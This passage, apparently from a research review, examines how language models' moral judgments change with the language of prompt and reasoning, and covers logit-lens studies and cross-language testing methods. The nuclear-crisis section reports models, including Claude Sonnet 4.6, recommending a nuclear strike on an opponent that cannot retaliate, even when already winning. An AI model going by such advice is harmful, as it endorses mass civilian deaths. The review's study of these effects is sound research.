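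The predicted reversal did not appear. Three of the four Chinese-developed models were more lenient in Chinese on both sets, and GLM was more lenient on one. Ernie, which rarely reasoned in English about Chinese stories, had the largest shift towards leniency in Chinese. This counts against foreignness as the explanation and suggests that the models associate leniency with Chinese itself, or with the persona of a Chinese speaker.

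The test is not decisive, because Chinese companies train their models on a great deal of English, so English could be the stronger language even in DeepSeek or Qwen. The dilemmas are also very different from those used in studies of people, since a quarrel over who may use the shower involves no greater good like saving five lives.

### Trolley dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin and colleagues used dilemmas closer to those in human studies, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They wrote 460 scenarios that varied the number of lives at stake and the victims' species, age, sex, fitness and social status, and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They asked 19 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, to complete a sentence saying whom the car should save. The models did no written reasoning first, so the study mainly tests the effect of input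 language.

Every model's preferences varied with the language. Llama 3.1 70B always saved humans over pets in most languages, but did so less consistently in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. In another group, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it showed almost no preference for fit people over unfit ones.

Jin and colleagues also used about 40 million human answers to measure how far each model's preferences were from those of people in the countries where a language is spoken. For most models, this distance was not significantly related to how many people speak the language. They took this as evidence that models are not worse aligned in less common languages. But the number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a model has seen in a language. Also, a model that understood nothing would choose each group half the time, which would look like a lack of bias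 against unfit people. The study therefore can't rule out that weaker command of a language causes some of the differences.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with human judgments more directly in *One Model, Many Morals*, testing 13 models in six languages. One of their four benchmarks had human answers collected separately in each language. On that benchmark, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, out of a perfect 1. The models therefore did not simply adopt the judgments of people who speak the language they were using.

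The low scores in those languages may have a cause other than a difference in the models' values. Guessing between two possible answers would usually score about 0.5, so the Hindi result may reflect unusable answers or a strong bias towards one option.

The reasoning varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations that Qwen 3.5 gave in each language. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in five of the six languages, and duty-based reasoning was the most common in Hindi. Duty was thus most prominent in the language with the lowest scores, whereas bilingual people tend to give duty less weight in their weaker language. These labels describe only Qwen's explanations, and they don't show whether it would actually push someone off a footbridge more often in English than in Hindi.

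### A nuclear crisis in English and Japanese

The largest effects come from a simulated war. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country, Alpha, in the last round of a game. Alpha has nuclear weapons, and its opponent, Beta, cannot retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expect to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, Alpha controls 55 percent of a resource and Beta controls 10 percent, so Alpha will win whether or not it launches.

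In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two countries were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When Alpha could win only by launching, the rates were 97 percent in English and 90 percent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English only when Alpha was already winning (13 percent against 53). Five other models launched in most runs in every language, which left little room for a reduction.

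Touchent then separated the reading language from the reasoning language, as Li and colleagues had done, using Claude Sonnet and the version in which Alpha is already winning. The instruction told the model which language to reason in but did not assign it an identity. Each cell in the table comes from 30 runs.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
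| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The input language probably matters, though less than the reasoning language. By Li and colleagues' formulas, the reasoning effect is 64.5 points and the input effect is 21.5. Touchent concludes that the input language doesn't drive the result, because the drop from 93 to 80 percent could be due to chance. But with Japanese reasoning, changing the prompt's language lowered the rate from 37 to 7 percent, a difference that chance would produce only about one time in a hundred.

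Telling Sonnet that it must reason in English raised the share of English runs in which it launched from 40 percent to 93 percent. This 53-point increase is almost as large as the 56-point drop from switching the instruction to Japanese.

It is also unclear how the written reasoning could have changed the decision, because the prompt asked for the action first and the reasoning afterwards. The text that Touchent analysed may therefore justify a choice already made. In Japanese, this text often mentioned moral costs or the lives of civilians. In English, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs that used moral language and in 11 of the 17 that didn't. Moral considerations may have restrained the model, or it may have explained its restraint in moral terms afterwards. Any hidden reasoning before the answer could have been in either language.

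Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects the memory of the atomic bombings. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and objects exposed to the bomb, including surviving pianos and streetcars. This explanation fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, which launched in every run in French and Portuguese. But it doesn't explain why, when Alpha was already winning, Sonnet never launched in French either. The word for Hiroshima appeared only once across 8,646 pieces of reasoning, so any influence of that history must be indirect.

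The result is hard to reconcile with a foreign language effect, which should have made Claude launch more often in Japanese if that is its weaker language. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the translations, and a slightly gentler Japanese prompt could have reduced launches. But the drop from 93 to 37 percent occurred with the English prompt, so translating the scenario can't have caused it.

### The language a model works in internally

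All these experiments control only the language a model writes in. To study what happens before it writes, researchers look at its layers, the successive stages of computation between reading a text and choosing the next word. After each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state, h. After the last one, it uses an output matrix, W, to turn the hidden state into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

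p = softmax(W h)

A method called the *logit lens* converts a hidden state from a middle layer into a prediction of the next word, as if the model had to choose the word there. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland used it on Llama 2. English words appeared in the middle layers even when the task involved only other languages. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, and the researchers suggested that it worked with abstract concepts that were closer to English than to other languages.

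Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued that English has a stronger influence. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before the French words did. Grammatical words such as *du* did not pass through English first. In Mandarin text, the share of words that passed through English ranged from 41 percent in Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages, to 71 percent in Gemma 2, trained mainly on English.

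Seeing an English word in a middle layer doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Schut and colleagues changed the hidden states directly. To make a model write about animals, for instance, they added a list of numbers derived from sentences about animals. Lists derived from English sentences generally worked better than lists derived from the language the model was writing in. This is the best evidence that the English-like states affect the output.

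Later work supports the idea that models share processing across languages more clearly than the idea that this processing centres on English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used the logit lens on mathematics problems. The correct answer emerged through the layers in a similar way in every language, and hidden states in widely used languages were the most similar to those in English. But this could also happen if hidden states in all widely used languages resembled one another, without English being central.

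The choice of method can also change the answer. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied the logit lens and two other methods to the same hidden states. The *tuned lens* first converts a middle layer's numbers into the form that the last layer would use. The third method ignores words and checks which language's typical hidden states a given state most resembles. They detected much more English with the logit lens than with the other two methods, which pointed more to the languages of the task. The output matrix may make English words easy to read out of states that are not especially English. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they could not say which method was right because nobody knows the true internal language.

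*Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that language models process text differently depending on its language. The researchers gave models short causal chains, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and asked for the final result. A small version of Qwen 1.5, with 1.8 billion parameters, paid more attention to the cause in Chinese and more to the effects in English. Chinese writers usually put the cause first. When the researchers reversed the order, the model's accuracy fell from about 91 to 77 percent in Chinese, but only from 91 to 88.5 percent in English.

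The smaller model may simply have had trouble parsing an unusual Chinese construction, although the result looks like a structure effect, with a habit of Chinese word order interfering with the model's reasoning. In versions of Qwen 1.5 with 7 billion parameters or more, accuracy on the reversed sentences was about as high in Chinese as in English, or higher. When the smaller model answered correctly in both languages, its hidden states became very similar in the final layers, which fits the evidence for shared concepts.

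None of these studies examined a model while it was making a moral judgment. Shared concepts could explain why the order of moral priorities hardly changed between English and Chinese, but they don't guarantee the same verdict. A phrase about family duty in a model's Chinese reasoning can still influence every later sentence and the final decision. The foreign language explanation also remains possible, because Chinese could be a foreign language even to Ernie and DeepSeek if they rely on English-like internal states.

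## How to test whether a model's choices depend on language

Whether a model should give the same answers in Korean and English depends on its use. A bank whose model advises customers on loans wants the same advice in both languages, but a researcher using a model to predict survey results in Seoul wants its answers to differ wherever Koreans and Americans differ. Anyone testing a model therefore has to decide, before comparing answers, whether to test that they stay the same across languages or that they differ as people's answers do.

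### Three claims and what to compare

| Claim | What to compare | What a shift between languages means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the model makes the same choice in every language | Its answers across languages, and across rewordings within each language | A fault, if it is larger than rewording alone produces |
| Fidelity: its answers in each language match those of the people who speak it | Its answers and those people's answers to the same questions | A success if people shift by about as much in the same direction, and otherwise a fault |
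| Grammar: a feature such as the future tense changes its choices | Its answers in many languages with the feature and many without it | Support for the claim, but only if the shift follows the feature across unrelated languages |

A model that answered like a typical American in every language would pass a test of consistency but fail a test of predicting survey answers in Seoul. Even if a model imitated Korean and American respondents perfectly, its answers wouldn't show whether grammar affects choices, because Koreans and Americans differ in so many other ways.

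A test of fidelity also has to specify which population the model should match, because a model whose Spanish answers match those of people in Seville may not match those of people in Lima.

### Translating the questions

Several people should translate each question independently, so that one translator's habits aren't mistaken for an effect of the language. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models the same questions in English and Norwegian. When the models had to answer in English, their answers averaged 428 words for the English questions and 268 for the Norwegian ones. But one Norwegian member of the team had translated all the questions. If the translations were brisker than the English originals, the models may have been matching that style.

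In back-translation, a second translator turns the question back into the original language without seeing the original, to catch changes of meaning. Won and Hu automated this for their advice questions. A program produced 32 translations of each question and turned each one back into English four times. It shortlisted the five translations that stayed closest to the original on average, then kept the one whose back-translations varied least. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the chosen translations averaged 0.976 for Spanish and 0.876 for Japanese. Translation is therefore more likely to explain a difference between Japanese and English advice than one between Spanish and English advice.

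Back-translation can also miss a problem. The Spanish word *ficha* means both a token and a gambling chip. One translator could turn "token" into *ficha* and a second could turn it back into "token", while Spanish readers think of a casino. Someone fluent in both languages therefore has to read the translation itself. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) recommend such a review in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). They also advise telling an AI translator which regional variety to use, such as the Spanish of Spain or of the United States. They warn that a model may translate questionnaires well into Spanish and Chinese but much worse into another language, so each language needs its own check.

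If researchers write every question in English first, they compare original English with translated Chinese, and translated text often sounds slightly unnatural. They can separate the effect of translation from the effect of the language by writing half of the questions in Chinese and translating those into English.

### How far wording alone moves the answers

Even a perfect translation rewords the question, and rewording alone can change a model's answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave several models self-driving-car dilemmas like those in the 107-language study, then changed details of the format that should make no difference. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer. It was the most consistent of the four models they tested in every format.

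| Change to the question | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Calling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 19.8% |
| Describing the second outcome first | 19.3% |
| Listing "Case 2" before "Case 1" | 36.7% |
| Asking "Can you respond with one word only?" instead of instructing it to | 11.3% |

Only 12.6 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's answers stayed the same across all 16 formats, compared with 1.3 percent for the smaller Llama 3 8B. Oh and Demberg concluded that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but their results don't support a claim that strong. If the changes had fallen on dilemmas at random, only about 2 percent of the 70B model's answers would have stayed the same across all the formats. The model was apparently steady on some dilemmas and close to undecided on others, as a person might be. The researchers also used a setting that lets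 answers vary by chance, so some would have changed even if the question had been identical each time.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may answer more consistently. But rewording a question still changes the answers of some newer models, as it did when Mistral Large 3 put a price on an hour's wait. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites similar evidence from opinion surveys, where models' answers depended on the order and labels of the options.

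A preference for one label can even look like a moral value. Oh and Demberg found that in an earlier set of these dilemmas, "Case 1" saved the pets in about three-quarters of the choices between people and pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to value pets above people. If it chose "Case 1" less often in Chinese, its concern for people would have seemed to depend on language. Putting each outcome first equally often prevents this error.

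To separate language from wording, a researcher needs many paraphrases in each language. Suppose a model judges whether the narrator of a story was in the wrong. Call the share of English wordings on which it says yes p, and the share of Chinese wordings q. Two English wordings picked at random get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), and two Chinese ones with probability 2q(1 − q). An English and a Chinese wording get different verdicts with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two rates from the third gives

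excess flip rate = (p − q)²

If a model picks a given option for 80 percent of English wordings (p) and 40 percent of Chinese wordings (q), an English and a Chinese wording will lead to different choices 56 percent of the time. But two wordings in the same language lead to different choices 40 percent of the time, averaged across the two languages, so language accounts for only 16 percentage points. Measuring this within-language baseline in both languages matters because a model may be less consistent in the language it handles less well.

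### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher measures the framing effect in one model. The model chooses the sure option more often when outcomes are framed as gains than when they are framed as losses, by 25 percentage points in English and 12 in Chinese. In each language, the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across paraphrases. These numbers are invented.

The difference between the languages is 13 points. With n wordings per language, its standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically be from the true difference, is

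standard error = √(10²/n + 10²/n)

| Wordings per language | Standard error | Approximate 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 points | −15 to 41 |
| 3 | 8.2 points | −3 to 29 |
| 10 | 4.5 points | 4 to 22 |
| 40 | 2.2 points | 9 to 17 |

The result from one wording per language is compatible with no difference between the languages, or even with a larger framing effect in Chinese. With ten wordings per language, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

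Running the same wording more often doesn't solve the problem. If a researcher ran one English and one Chinese wording 1,000 times in each frame, the true standard error would be 14.5 points, but it would seem to be about 3 if the researcher ignored the variation between paraphrases. The 13-point difference would look conclusive, although two other wordings might reverse it. Dividing the same number of runs among ten wordings in each language, with 100 runs per frame for each wording, would reduce the true standard error to about 5.5 points.

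Testing ten paraphrases of one story shows only how the model treats that story. In the study of border and trade disputes, the framing effect differed more between English stories than between English and French. A good test therefore uses many stories, each in both languages, and calculates the difference between languages for each story, so that an unusual story affects both languages alike.

Even a well-measured 13-point difference would mean different things under the three claims. The model would fail on consistency, but it would succeed on fidelity if English and Chinese speakers also differed by about 13 points. With only two languages, the difference would provide almost no evidence about the effect of grammar.

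### Repeated answers, length limits and refusals

The researcher still needs to ask each question repeatedly, because a single answer may be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues asked each question once in each combination of languages. This is enough to compare averages over 68 questions, but it can't show whether the language mattered for any particular question. The researcher should also alternate between languages. If all the English runs are in March and all the Chinese runs are in June, a model update in between could look like an effect of language.

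Limits on answer length can also affect languages unequally. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When Nguyen and colleagues used Norwegian for both questions and answers, the answers had 20 percent fewer words but 31 percent more tokens than in the all-English condition. Three of the models had a limit of 1,000 tokens, and some answers, mostly in Norwegian, ended mid-sentence. A model that reasons before it chooses could reach the limit in one language before making a decision. A generous limit prevents this. The researcher should also control the reasoning language separately from the input language, as in the four-way test of moral verdicts.

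Refusals can also depend on language. Content filters on three of the five models blocked the question "Is it ethical to genetically modify humans?" in Norwegian but not in English. Nguyen and colleagues excluded such questions, which was reasonable in a study of length. A study of choices should report the refusal rate in each language, because excluding refused questions could remove those on which language matters most.

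Questions with an obvious answer show whether a model can do the task in a given language. Oh and Demberg included choices between killing a group of people and sparing the same group. Models that answered the dilemmas erratically were highly accurate on these questions, so they could evidently follow the instructions. If a model's accuracy on such questions fell sharply in Swahili, a change in its answers to the dilemmas would more likely reflect poor comprehension than different values.

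### Choosing the languages and the questions

A test of grammar needs languages from different families, because related languages share much besides the feature in question. One efficient design takes a pair from each family, such as English (strong-FTR) and Dutch (weak-FTR) from the Germanic family, and counts each pair once. If grammar had no effect, five pairs would all differ in the same direction about 6 percent of the time, and six pairs about 3 percent. This simple count therefore needs at least six families to meet the usual 5 percent threshold, and more if any pair disagrees. The language with the feature should have more training text in some pairs and less in others, so that an effect of the model's ability is not mistaken for an effect of grammar.

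The questions should be new, since a model may have read the published experiments and their results. A researcher can change the story and the numbers, and keep the new questions unpublished until testing is over. A researcher can also include the original question as a check. If a model shows the framing effect on the 600-person disease problem but not on equivalent new ones, it is probably recalling the original.

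Nobody has published human answers to new questions, so a researcher who uses new questions to test fidelity has to collect those answers. A test of consistency doesn't need human answers.

### Comparing models with people

Which people researchers should compare a model with depends on what the model is supposed to match. To test whether it predicts how Koreans and Americans differ, researchers should question native speakers of each language. To test whether it reproduces an effect of language itself, they should randomly assign bilinguals to one language or the other.

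The human data are often less precise than the model data. If 500 people take part in a framing experiment, with 125 in each combination of language and description, the standard error of the difference in framing effect between the languages is about 9 points. Matching the 4.5 points that ten wordings gave for the model would take about 2,000 people. With fewer people, a model could seem to match human choices only because the human estimate is too imprecise to reveal a difference.

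A model also has to match the size of a human difference, not just its direction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites two large comparisons in which models overestimated the size of human effects. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated American respondents were poor at estimating public opinion, especially among Republicans and Black adults. Its companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers seem nearly universal. A model that did the same with language communities would show a language effect in the right direction, but too large.

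Hullman and colleagues favour *statistical calibration*, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. In its simplest form,

corrected average = model's average in the large sample + (people's average − model's average in the small sample)

Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of 10,000 Korean speakers would choose the sure option. Suppose also that researchers test 300 real Korean speakers, and 48 percent choose it, while the model predicted 58 percent for that group. The model overestimated by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 50 percent. This correction removes the model's average error if the 300 people represent the same population as the 10,000. The result is much better than an estimate from the 300 people's answers alone only if the model also predicts individual choices fairly well.

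Each language needs its own correction. For respondents in Nanjing, GPT-4o overestimated the risk-aversion parameter r by about 0.23 in English and 0.82 in Chinese. Applying the English correction to the Chinese answers would leave most of the error, about 0.59, which would look like an effect of language.

### When the human finding is in doubt

A comparison between a model and people is only as reliable as the human result. If a model working in Mandarin answered questions about months faster after vertical pictures, its behavior would match the result of Boroditsky's 2001 experiment, which she could not reliably repeat. The match would not show that the model behaves like Mandarin speakers, because the model might have learned the published claim, or the test might share a flaw with the original experiment.

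Models also produce effects that people don't show. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison of models with 156 psychology and management experiments. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. These are the highest rates among the models tested, and they may come from different models. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be no evidence that people show the effect, because the result would be about as likely if they didn't.

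A disputed finding can also be too vague to serve as a benchmark. Experiments on the foreign language effect vary so much that, in the largest meta-analysis, the predicted range for a new experiment includes shifts in both directions. A model could shift either way and still count as a match. Using one famous experiment as the target would make the test look stricter, but which model passed would depend on the experiment chosen.

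The best solution is to give people and models the same new questions at about the same time, and to judge the models against the people's answers, whether or not those answers agree with the literature. If this is too expensive, researchers can begin with findings that have held up, such as the effect of agentive wording on blame among Americans. A model that shows no such effect in English is a doubtful substitute for American respondents on questions of blame.

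Well-supported null results are useful too. For example, changing only the tense of an offer doesn't make people more patient. If a model became more patient when a German offer changed from the future to the present tense, it would be showing an effect not found in people, probably picked up from Chen's hypothesis.

A researcher can report that a model's choices differ between languages even when no reliable human result exists, and such a difference matters to anyone who relies on the model's advice. But without a human result for comparison, the researcher has no basis for calling the difference human-like, or for calling a model that shows no difference unfaithful to human behavior.

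### Current guidance and reporting

Rothschild and colleagues treat translation and simulated respondents separately, so a researcher who simulates people in several languages has to combine the two sets of advice. They ask whether a model's output represents what it is meant to measure (validity), how accurate it is (performance), whether reasonable changes in wording or model alter the conclusion (sensitivity), and whether the same procedure gives the same result when repeated (reliability). In a multilingual study, researchers must answer these questions for every language, because a model could be consistent and accurate in English but neither in Thai.

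They consider simulated answers the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, particularly when used for more than pretesting and exploratory work. They recommend including at least some human respondents when simulated answers replace people. They also want researchers to decide, before using a model, how accurate it must be, so that researchers can't lower the standard after seeing the results. Researchers testing for language effects should also choose the languages, paraphrases and models in advance.

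AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) states that AI-generated responses are not research participants, and that public opinion studies must label any they include as AI-generated. Rothschild and colleagues would also require researchers to disclose what they used AI for, how many humans answered, and how people checked the output.

Researchers should report results separately for each exact version of a model. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, all five models gave shorter answers to English questions when they answered in Norwegian than when they answered in English. But the difference ranged from 0.78 standard deviations for Phi-4 to 4.42 for GPT-4o, so the overall figure of 1.32 describes neither model. Companies also update models without notice. Rothschild and colleagues suggest rerunning a fixed set of questions at intervals. If the answers have changed in Korean but not in English, an earlier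 finding about how the model's choices differ between the two languages may no longer hold.
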